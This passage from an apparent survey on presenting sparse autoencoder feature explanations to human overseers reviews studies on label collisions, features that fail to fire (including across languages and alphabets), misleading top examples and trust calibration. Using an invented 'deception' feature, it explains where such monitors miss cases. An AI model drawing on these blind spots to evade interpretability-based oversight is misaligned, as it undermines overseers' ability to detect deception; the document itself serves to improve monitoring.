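A random sample of features would probably share labels less often, since much of this collection concerns singular and plural grammar. Some of the sharing may also be harmless, because a model can represent the same concept in several layers. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared at least as often, but has not measured this. Shared labels still matter to anyone who reads that "the deception feature" was inactive during a test, because if the model has twelve features with that label, the other eleven may have been active.

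Ordinary scores can't detect a collision, because they compare the label with one feature at a time. McCann proposes comparing the feature with its neighbours, the features that fire on the most similar texts. A judge sees the label and two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and decides which text fits the label better. If the judge is right only half the time, the label doesn't distinguish the two features. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary score. That is too much for a whole SAE but practical for the few features an audit depends on.

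### Features that fail to fire

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature fires on text like the text that activates it. They gave a language model 15 activating passages, with no label, and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. (In early trials they included machine-written labels as well, and the new passages activated the features less often. The labels were sometimes too general.)

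Most features scored well on sensitivity, but of 1,347 features in a large SAE with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Eight features with scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero. Three of these zeros may be artefacts, because the new passages opened with the words that should have activated the feature. Each zero is also based on only ten passages, and a feature that activates on a quarter of such passages would miss all ten about 6% of the time.

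About 6% of the apparently well-explained features missed at least half of the passages that should have activated them. The share could be higher among features in general, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up about four-fifths of their sample. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. An overseer who switches to a larger SAE for finer labels may therefore get features that activate less reliably.

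Language is another reason features fail to fire. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features were active at the end of each. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so Karne tested both. Many features responded to the same meaning in different languages. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the features active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

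Karne then selected features that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and had Neuronpedia labels describing a subject rather than a language or a spelling. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on every other version of the sentence. The table shows how often the features did not fire on those versions.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
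|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labeled "political leaders" fired on three versions of a sentence about a leader named Hu, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Karne suspects the cause is training data, since Serbian makes up only about 0.2% of web pages and Serbs write more often in the Latin alphabet.

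The gap between English and Serbian is partly a product of the method, because Karne chose features that already fired on English and Russian. That choice does not explain the difference between the two alphabets. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired earlier counts as a miss. In some cases, a more general feature may fire in place of the missing one. A feature's label shows none of this. If "deception" features behave the same way, an overseer who monitors a model in several languages will miss more deception in some languages than in others, without knowing which.

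### Explanations with several parts

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, tried to make explanations narrower and more complete. They replaced the single phrase with an explanation made of separate components, so that a feature with two meanings can have a description for each. Their explainer refines a tree of candidate explanations step by step. They also test explanations on text that resembles what activates the feature but doesn't activate it.

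A passage about flattery would be a much harder test of the label "deception" than a random passage about football. Ma and colleagues report that the component format and the tree both made explanations fit features better, and that the near misses exposed biases in existing methods. These results don't show whether the formats also help people spot a bad explanation, and a longer explanation could simply look more authoritative.

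A less demanding step in the same direction is to show the explainer, from the start, some text that does not activate the feature. To get more precise labels, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gave a language model ten documents that activated the feature and ten that did not.

### Why a fluent label invites overtrust

There are good reasons to expect people to overtrust labels, but little direct evidence that they do. No published experiment appears to have compared people's confidence in one-phrase labels for SAE features with the labels' accuracy.

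Two small studies partly address the question. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of machine-written interpretations of 40 features. Their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with an automated score on 38 and 37 of the 40. But a plausible label can still be wrong, even one like "English negative contractions" that would strike most people as excellent.

Tian and colleagues had annotators compare new passages with a feature's activating examples, without telling them whether the feature had fired. The annotators rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of those that activated it. The study used only 62 non-activating passages and 24 activating ones, and at least one of the researchers was an annotator. But if people can't tell from the examples which passages won't activate a feature,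 people who have only a label are unlikely to do better.

The rest is inference. A wrong label is usually as fluent as a right one, so readers can't tell from its style that it is wrong. A familiar word like "deception" also implies everything it ordinarily means, including an intention to mislead, although the explainer worked from only 20 passages. A single label also tends to leave out doubt. The experts in McCann's collection added notes to 70 of their labels, and 39 of these notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except", which a website that shows only the label omits.

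### Wording a better label

A better label for the invented feature would first state what the feature covers across its whole range of activations, using the plainest accurate words. "Keeping information from someone" is better than "deception" because it does not imply a motive.

Some common phrases are ambiguous and best avoided. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues studied contain "related to". In "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, the related items could be Italian food, pizza toppings or both. "Specifically" causes a similar problem in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", where it is unclear whether question marks count.

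Researchers should next look for exceptions by running the model on new passages that fit the label, translations of those passages into any other language the model will be used in, and passages on similar topics that don't fit the label. Suppose the invented feature fires on 71 of 100 new English passages about keeping information from someone, on 48 of the same passages in Serbian, and on 4 of 100 passages about flattery or counterfeit goods. Researchers should report these numbers with the label. With 100 passages, the 71% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

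The label should also make clear whether it describes what activates the feature, what the feature does to the output, or what the model intends. McCann's collection contains both "plural subjects" and "promotes plural verbs", and the word "promotes" shows that the second describes an effect on the output. Machine-written labels may blur this difference. EleutherAI, a research group, has experimented with giving its explainer both the passages that activate a feature and the tokens that the feature makes more likely, so the resulting phrase could describe either. If nobody has tested the feature's effect on the output, the card should mention that.

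Finally, the card needs the feature's layer and number, in case other features share its name. The invented feature's card might then look like this:

| Layer 20, feature 4117 | Keeping information from someone |
|---|---|
| Fires on | People keeping information from someone (62% of activating passages), surprise parties and gifts (25%), passwords and encryption (13%) |
| Exceptions | Misses about 3 in 10 English passages about keeping information from someone, and about half in Serbian. Rarely fires on flattery or counterfeits |
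| Kind of claim | What activates the feature. Its effect on the model's output is untested |
| Tests | 1,000 activating passages from the whole range; 100 new passages, each in English and Serbian; 100 near misses |

A list of search results has room only for the top line, perhaps with "also surprise parties, passwords" after it. The full card is for an overseer who plans to rely on the feature. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that an English document describes someone keeping information from someone else, and the feature does not fire on it. Since the feature misses 29% of such documents and rarely fires on others, the chance falls to about 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.9), or 3%. For a Serbian document it falls only to between 5 and 6%, whereas with the one-word card she might well have taken the chance to be zero.

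## Showing a list of examples

An example list leaves the interpretation to the reader, who has to work out for herself what the passages have in common. The invented feature's list might begin like this:

| Activation | Passage |
|---|---|
| 9.8 | She slid the letter under the mattress before her husband came upstairs |
| 9.6 | He swore to the auditors that the second ledger had never existed |
| 9.5 | The brothers agreed not to tell their mother about the diagnosis |

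Researchers have tested lists of examples on people more than any of the other three formats. Most of these studies used images, and hardly any recorded participants' confidence in a way that can be compared with their accuracy.

### Recognising what activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues ran the founding experiment. It compared two ways of showing people what activates a unit in the middle of an image network, using either photographs that activate the unit strongly or synthetic images that an algorithm makes by adjusting pixels to push the activation as high as possible. In the standard version, participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, then picked which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. They rated their confidence on a three-point scale and then learned the right answer.

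In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units. They got 92% right with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without any examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 23 people judged 80 units, and the researchers varied how many images they showed. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, people got 73% right with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they got 91% right with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The ten experts in this group did no better than the 13 lay people, so an overseer probably doesn't need to know much about neural networks to read such a list.

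Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best people could do, so they asked easy questions. Out of 50,000 photographs, the right answer was always among the 110 or so that activated the unit most, and the wrong answer was among the 20 that activated it least. Participants never had to judge a near miss or a photograph from the middle of the range.

People can also score above chance on this task without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the task, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit, and kept the weakly activating images. Participants still got 60.0% right for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who sees corn in the weakly activating images can rule out a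 new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. This kind of elimination can't explain the 73%, because those participants saw no weakly activating images, but it probably contributed to the 92%.

The confidence ratings are mildly encouraging. On correct answers, participants chose "very confident" much more often with photographs than with synthetic images, so they were surer with the format that made them more accurate. Calibration depends just as much on confidence in wrong answers, which Borowski and colleagues chart separately in an appendix, but the ten participants in the first experiment gave only about 36 wrong answers in total with photographs. Like the seven-point scale discussed earlier, the three-point scale also can't show whether "very confident" was too confident. And participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which is feedback that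 teaches people when to be sure and that overseers rarely get.

### Knowing which part matters

Recognising more images of the same kind is easier than knowing what in them activates the unit. If every photograph on a list shows a dog's face, the unit may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can tell which part of an image matters. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

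The researchers analysed responses from 50 people, recruited online, for each kind of example. People who saw no examples got 60% right, perhaps by assuming that the main object in the photograph mattered. People who saw nine photographs, nine synthetic images or a mixture got about 67%. A group that saw photographs with everything except the most important patch blurred did no better. The gain of about seven points is small compared with the roughly 40 points that photographs added in the earlier experiment, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

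A reader of the invented feature's list has the same problem. The three passages above are about hiding information, but they are also about guilt and bad news, and the feature could be responding to either. To find out, researchers can change one thing in a passage and measure the activation again. If the feature doesn't activate on "The brothers agreed to tell their mother about the diagnosis", then bad news in a family is not enough to activate it. A list that puts this sentence next to the original shows the reader this.

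Gu and colleagues did something similar with images by turning a feature up or down inside an image model and converting the result back into a picture. For one bird feature, the strongly and weakly activating photographs suggested that it tracked pale tail feathers, but it might also have tracked the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. When they turned the feature up, the tail became whiter. Adding such pictures to lists that already had strong and weak examples raised GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy at predicting activations in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Nobody appears to have tested the pictures on people.

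### Finding the odd passage out

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to the photograph experiments for language models. A reader sees five 32-token passages, four of which activate an SAE feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Highlighting marks the tokens on which the feature is active, and the odd passage has random tokens highlighted so that it doesn't stand out. The four activating passages always come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range.

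Readers picked out the odd passage 64% of the time across 105 features from a small language model, compared with 20% by chance. On the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. (Paulo and Belrose's 2025 preprint reported 65% across 56 features, and also 78% on the strongest activations.) Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. So people can often see what a feature's passages have in common without a written explanation.

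The readers, however, were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They know how SAE features tend to behave, and they saw each feature 10 to 20 times, though in random order to limit what they could learn along the way. Ordinary overseers might do worse. Also, the passage that didn't belong was just one that activated some other feature, and it seldom came close to fitting. The readers did not report their confidence, so the experiment shows how much people can learn from a list but not whether they can tell when they are wrong.

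Readers of lists probably go wrong most often on near misses, passages that resemble a feature's real examples but don't activate it. In the sensitivity study by Tian and colleagues, annotators could hardly tell such passages from the real examples, but they rated passages from unrelated features "unrelated" or "weakly related" all 16 times. A list seems to help readers catch gross errors, such as a list attached to the wrong feature, much more than subtle ones.

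### Agreement and confidence

If several people infer different meanings from the same list of examples, most of them must be wrong. Colin and colleagues measured how much people agree in a study with 377 participants and SAE features from six image models. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps marking where it was active in them, and a synthetic image. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In another, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

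To measure agreement, the researchers converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. A score of 1 would mean the descriptions were equivalent. The typical feature scored between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the image model. The scores measure similarity, not the share of people who agreed, and are more useful for comparing models than on their own.

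Average confidence was highest, at 3.68, for an image model called DINOv2. Yet people agreed least about DINOv2's features, and their clicks were the least accurate, scoring 71 on a scale where chance is 50 and the best model reached 86. Their descriptions also fitted the photographs second worst. The comparison covers only six models, whose average confidence differed by just 0.3 points, and it measures how well the descriptions fitted by using another image model rather than the feature itself. Still, it is the most direct evidence available that people can feel most confident about the example lists they understand least.

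Two people can easily check whether they agree on what a list of examples shows by writing down their interpretations before they talk. Disagreement is a good reason for doubt, but they should trust an interpretation only slightly more because they agree on it, since two people who read the same misleading list will probably make the same mistake.

### Lists against descriptions

As reported earlier, GPT-5.6-Terra predicted activations better from example images than from its own written descriptions. This could suggest that overseers should prefer lists to labels, but a smaller comparison by Gu and colleagues supports a slightly different conclusion. Using 200 features and 1,000 pairs of bird photographs, they gave the judge either a set of images or a description written from those same images.

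| What the explanation draws on | Accuracy with the images | Accuracy with a description of them |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| Both, plus pictures with the feature turned up and down | 72.9% | 67.1% |

With only strongly activating photographs, the two formats differed by half a point on 1,000 pairs, which could easily be chance. Adding weakly activating photographs helped this judge much more than switching formats did, and a description based on both kinds beat a list of only the strongest photographs. The advantage of the images grew as the evidence became richer, presumably because a single sentence can convey only so much of it.

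### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most example lists show the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that such lists can be badly misleading. They took neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, and looked for the sentences that activated it most in several text collections. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would have formed a clear and confident theory of the neuron that the other two lists contradicted.

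Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers annotated the top ten sentences for 25 neurons, along with sets of random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, and the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. The researchers also tested 33 random directions in the model's activation space, which they had no reason to think were meaningful, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore very poor evidence that a neuron or direction represents anything.

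Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences from Quora and from Wikipedia come from different parts of the space. The rest of the explanation is that people readily see patterns, even in random sentences. Among 29 sets of ten random sentences, both annotators saw a pattern in four, and one of the two saw a pattern in another eleven. At least one annotator therefore saw a pattern in about half of the sets.

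The experiment used neurons, which are usually polysemantic. SAE features may well be more consistent, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on them. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the problem for neurons that promote a specific next token. It drew top examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and every set of examples came from at least two of them. This makes a shared pattern more convincing, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could survive if a neuron's highest activations occur in only one kind of text.

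A feature's meaning can also change with its strength, even within one collection. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, five passages that all activated the same feature, four from the strongest tenth of its range and one from the weakest. If strong and weak passages were alike, the model would have picked out the weak one 20% of the time. It did so 51% of the time. Some of this may reflect intensity, as when a feature for anger responds weakly to mild irritation. Some of it probably reflects different meanings, which is what happens with the invented feature. Here are its 1,000 activating passages, sorted by activation:

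| Activation | Hiding information | Surprise parties and gifts | Passwords and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 200 | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| Next 200 | 160 | 35 | 5 |
| Middle 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Next 200 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Weakest 200 | 60 | 75 | 65 |

A list of the top 20 passages shows only the first of these meanings. Readers may also find a pattern they have seen themselves harder to doubt than a machine-generated label, though none of these studies tested that.

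The odd-passage experiment is evidence that weak activations are not mostly noise and can be worth an overseer's time. Readers still did much better than chance on weakly activating passages, and for the clearest features they were right more than 75% of the time. But if an overseer will investigate only when the activation is as high as in the strongest 200 passages, 95% of her cases will concern hiding information, at least on similar text, and the weaker passages matter little. The list should therefore cover the range of activations she will act on.

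### Choosing the examples

No experiment has established the best mix of examples for human readers. The evidence above suggests that the mix below is a reasonable starting point for a feature that an overseer may act on however strongly it activates. The reading times assume 32-token passages (about 24 words) and a speed of 240 words a minute.

| Part of the list | Passages | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
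| Strongest: two from each of three text collections | 6 | 36 seconds |
| Random: five from each fifth of the activation range | 25 | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| Near misses | 9 | 54 seconds |

The strongest passages show the feature most clearly. Researchers should pick them from each collection separately, because otherwise the largest collection may supply them all. One collection should resemble the text where the overseer will rely on the feature, such as transcripts of the model at work. If the three pairs have nothing in common, as with neuron 221, the reader will see that within a minute.

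The random passages show how much of the feature's activity each meaning accounts for. To choose them, researchers pool the activating passages from all the collections, sort them by activation, split them into five groups and draw five from each. The groups should contain equal numbers of passages so that a meaning's share of the list estimates its share of the pool. For the invented feature, the 25 passages would include on average between 15 and 16 about hiding information, 6 about surprise parties and 3 about passwords. The list would contain no password passages about 2% of the time and at most one about 13% of the time. A reader who saw only one might dismiss it as a fluke.

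Near misses take more work to find than random inactive passages, but random passages mainly help readers eliminate wrong answers, and almost any theory of the feature fits them. Gu and colleagues built test pairs from photographs that were more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, but in each pair one photograph activated the feature less than 15% as strongly as the other. Researchers could search for pairs of passages in the same way, using a model that measures how similar two texts are. They could also edit activating passages one detail at a time, as with the brothers and their mother.

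Researchers should show each passage with its activation and source, and label the near misses. Shading that reflects the strength of the activation may work better than an outline. GPT-5.6-Terra got 70.6% of predictions right when Gu and colleagues marked the active parts of bird photographs with graded colours, and 67.0% when they drew contours around those parts. Passages also need enough context. Tian and colleagues found that many features no longer activated on their own examples once these were cut to ten tokens on either side of the active one. Researchers should therefore run the model again on the shortened passages and lengthen any on which the feature no longer activates.

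Even a good list says little about rare meanings. If a meaning makes up 2% of a feature's activating passages, 25 random ones will miss it 60% of the time. In general, a random sample of n passages includes at least one example of a meaning with share s with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

so a 95% chance of catching a 2% meaning takes 149 passages, or about 15 minutes of reading. A language model can read far more than that and pass on anything that doesn't fit, although it may also overlook things.

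The list of 40 takes four minutes to read, and longer to think about. Reading such lists for a hundred features would take nearly seven hours, whereas reading a hundred labels takes about three minutes. An overseer can use labels to find the features that matter, then read the full lists for those. If she has only one minute for a feature, ten random passages from across the range are a better choice than the 20 strongest, because they have about a three in four chance of including passwords, while the 20 strongest take twice as long to read and include none.

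## Offering several meanings with probabilities

An overseer can read a list of possible meanings with probabilities in a few seconds, and the invented feature's list includes the surprise parties and passwords that the single label left out. But the percentages can mean two very different things.

### Shares and credences

The 62% next to "hiding information" may be a share, meaning the proportion of activating passages with that meaning. It may also be a credence, meaning the probability that hiding information is the feature's one true meaning. These two cards have the same numbers:

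| Layer 20, feature 4117 | Share of activating passages |
|---|---|
| Hiding information | 62% |
| Surprise parties and gifts | 25% |
| Passwords and encryption | 13% |

| Layer 20, feature 4117 | Probability that this is the only meaning |
|---|---|
| Hiding information | 62% |
| Surprise parties and gifts | 25% |
| Passwords and encryption | 13% |

For a single activation, both cards give a 62% chance that the passage concerns hiding information, but their forecasts differ from the second activation on. If the numbers are shares, the chance stays at 62% whatever the first passage was about. If they are credences, one passage about hiding information shows that this reading is the correct one, so the chance for the next rises to 100%. The chance that ten activations in a row concern hiding information is 0.62¹⁰, or 0.8%, with the first card and 62% with the second.

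The first card is correct, but suppose an overseer reads it as if it were the second. She investigates one activation, finds an employee concealing a loss, decides that the feature detects concealment, and stops checking. About 38 of the next 100 activations will concern parties or passwords, and she will treat them all as suspicious.

The reverse mistake is to read credences as shares. For example, researchers may be unsure whether a feature responds to hiding information or to guilt, since many passages contain both. An overseer who reads their credences as shares will think the feature responds to both, when a few more tests could show which one it responds to. More evidence pushes credences towards 0 or 100%, whereas estimates of shares settle at the true values.

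People misread everyday percentages in a similar way. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York about what such a forecast means. The standard meaning is that it rains on three in ten days with conditions like these. In every European city, people judged this the least appropriate interpretation, preferring "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area". Gigerenzer and colleagues advise experts to state the class of events to which a probability refers. For a feature, this includes stating the range of activations, because each meaning's share can change with the feature's strength.

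### How researchers make the lists

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, build a list of meanings for each feature. They run a model over web text, rank the excerpts by the feature's average activation, and take 1,000 spread evenly through the top 1%. Another model converts each excerpt into numbers that represent its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the excerpts into five groups. A language model then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in each group and writes a label.

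PRISM always produces five labels. If a feature has only one meaning, the labels repeat it. For example, almost all the labels for one feature mentioned units of time. PRISM therefore also measures how similar the labels are, but it does not give them percentages. Researchers could calculate shares from the sizes of the groups, though for a neuron that is active on most text, those shares would leave out nearly all of its activity.

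To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues generated text to fit each one and measured how often the feature activated more strongly on this text than on other text. Chance would give a score of 0.5. The last column shows the score of a single label from an existing method.

| Features tested | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
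| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SAE features, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Taking the best of five labels inflates the score. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the labels among the GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about as much as a single genuine label. An overseer reads all five, so the average is more relevant to her, and for SAE features it is no better than chance. (The average of 0.43 may be too low, because the published formula gives no credit for ties and an SAE feature can easily be at zero on both texts.) At least for SAE features, many of the extra meanings on such a list may be wrong.

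Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron in an image model as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that an image contains the concept, taken from human labels or SigLIP. They fit the weights on 70% of their images, adding concepts one at a time until another would help too little, up to a maximum of ten. The explanation of one neuron begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. This neuron also responds to dogs, but less strongly, so methods that use only the images with the strongest responses miss the dogs.

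A weight of 2.78 for snowmobiles means that the predicted activation is 2.78 higher if the image certainly contains a snowmobile than if it certainly does not. Snowmobiles could have the largest weight and still account for few of the neuron's activations, because few images contain one. An overseer who saw the weights rescaled to add up to 100% would very likely misread them as shares of the neuron's activations or as probabilities that each meaning is correct.

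Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations on a fifth of the images, which they had kept out of the fitting. In one network, predicted and actual activations correlated at 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best method that gives a single label. Weaker activations were also worth explaining, because the 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of 50,000, accounted for only about 1.5% of its effect on the network's output.

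### Getting the numbers and checking them

Researchers can estimate the shares by drawing a random sample of passages, as recommended for example lists, and having readers assign each passage to a meaning or to "none of these". They can then check the shares by repeating the count on passages not used to write the list. If the invented feature's shares are right, about 95% of samples of 200 new passages will contain between 110 and 138 passages about hiding information. A count of 95 would be strong evidence that the shares do not hold for the new text.

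Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use resampling to estimate a probability for each concept a neuron might represent. They draw images at random, with replacement, from their collection until they have a new collection of the same size, then run an existing labeling method on it. They do this 100 times, and a concept chosen in 70 rounds gets a probability of 70%. To make a list, they add concepts, starting with the most frequent, until the list covers at least 95 rounds.

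This procedure measures how stable a label is, and a stable label can be wrong. An explainer that read only the top 20 passages from each resampled collection would give the invented feature the same incomplete label almost every time, so that label would get a probability near 100%.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance that their list contains the right concept. They assume that the right concept is among the candidates and fits the neuron better than every other candidate by a fixed margin. They also treat the 100 rounds as independent, although all of them resample the same images, so the real chance may be lower than the calculated limit.

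Researchers could also ask the explainer for a probability. Wherever a probability comes from, they can't check it using one feature alone, because the proposed meaning is either right or wrong. They have to check the probabilities for many features together, with a calibration curve or a Brier score.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Nobody appears to have tested whether people place the right amount of trust in explanations that give several possible meanings for a model feature, each with a probability. The evidence comes from other tasks, such as judging whether an AI's answer to an exam question is right.

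In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were hard enough that most participants could not check the AI's answers themselves. Half of those answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

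The study had five conditions with 25 people each. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model DeepSeek R1 produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted answers that were wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
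|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their data are too weak to show this. The percentages fit 110 accepted answers in the two-sided condition, of which 45 were wrong, and 110 with the answer alone, of which 52 were wrong. The difference is seven answers, or 6.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

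√(0.409 × 0.591 / 110 + 0.473 × 0.527 / 110) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because each person contributed several of the judgements.

Full reasoning traces and summaries also seemed to help. Participants judged 60.4% of answers correctly with traces, the same share as with two-sided arguments. People who saw summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. On problems that participants said they did not know how to solve, which is closest to an overseer's situation, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with traces and 56.7% with two-sided arguments.

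The two-sided arguments may still make people more cautious. Traces and one-sided arguments raised the acceptance of right answers to about 75%, but people who saw them still accepted 54 to 58% of the wrong ones. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of the five conditions. This lower rate would be useful if a larger study confirms it, since accepting a wrong explanation can do more harm than rejecting a right one. But if accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, as in the earlier example, participants in every condition would have done better to reject everything.

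*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested explanations for both sides of factual claims. People who read them were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong. The same was true of people who read one-sided explanations. Across the conditions where people had help, average confidence in wrong judgements stayed above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

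Arguments against an answer are also only a rough substitute for alternative meanings. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the case against a correct answer consists mostly of mistakes someone might have made in the calculation. An alternative meaning such as "surprise parties and gifts, 25%" is a specific claim that an overseer can check by reading passages.

### Displayed confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing people a model's confidence helped calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with the model's help. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the fact that when a right answer and a wrong one are shown with the same confidence, people can't tell which is which. An overseer looking at ten features, each with a leading meaning at 60%, has the same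 problem, because even if the probabilities are well calibrated, she can't tell from them which of the leading meanings are wrong.

Better calibration and better decisions can conflict. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's final decisions were more accurate when the display overstated the AI's confidence.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied confidence expressed in words. Their 301 participants read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, participants scored 0.59 to 0.60 on how well their estimates separated correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answers scored 0.75 to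 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be correct.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording and also rose with the length of the explanation, although long explanations did not improve discrimination (0.54, against 0.57 for a bare statement of certainty). When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, both calibration and discrimination were better than with ordinary explanations. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. An overseer who has doubts can often do more, such as ask for another test.

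People also respond to expressions of confidence that carry no information. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to factual questions with step-by-step reasoning. To some answers they added a sentence expressing certainty or doubt, regardless of whether the reasoning was correct. People accepted 96% of answers with a sentence expressing certainty, 91% without an added sentence and 84% with one expressing doubt. Flaws in the reasoning mattered less, as people accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% with incorrect reasoning. A made-up "62%" could well have a similar effect, so researchers should not publish probabilities they have not checked.

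More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily increase trust or satisfaction. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, 96 people saw only accuracy percentages for image classifiers, and 100 also saw a map of the images on which a classifier was uncertain. The two groups did not differ detectably in satisfaction or on the main trust scale. Some participants found the map's background colours confusing. The satisfaction and trust results are only ratings, so the map may have helped in ways the questionnaire did not measure.

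### Sets of possible answers

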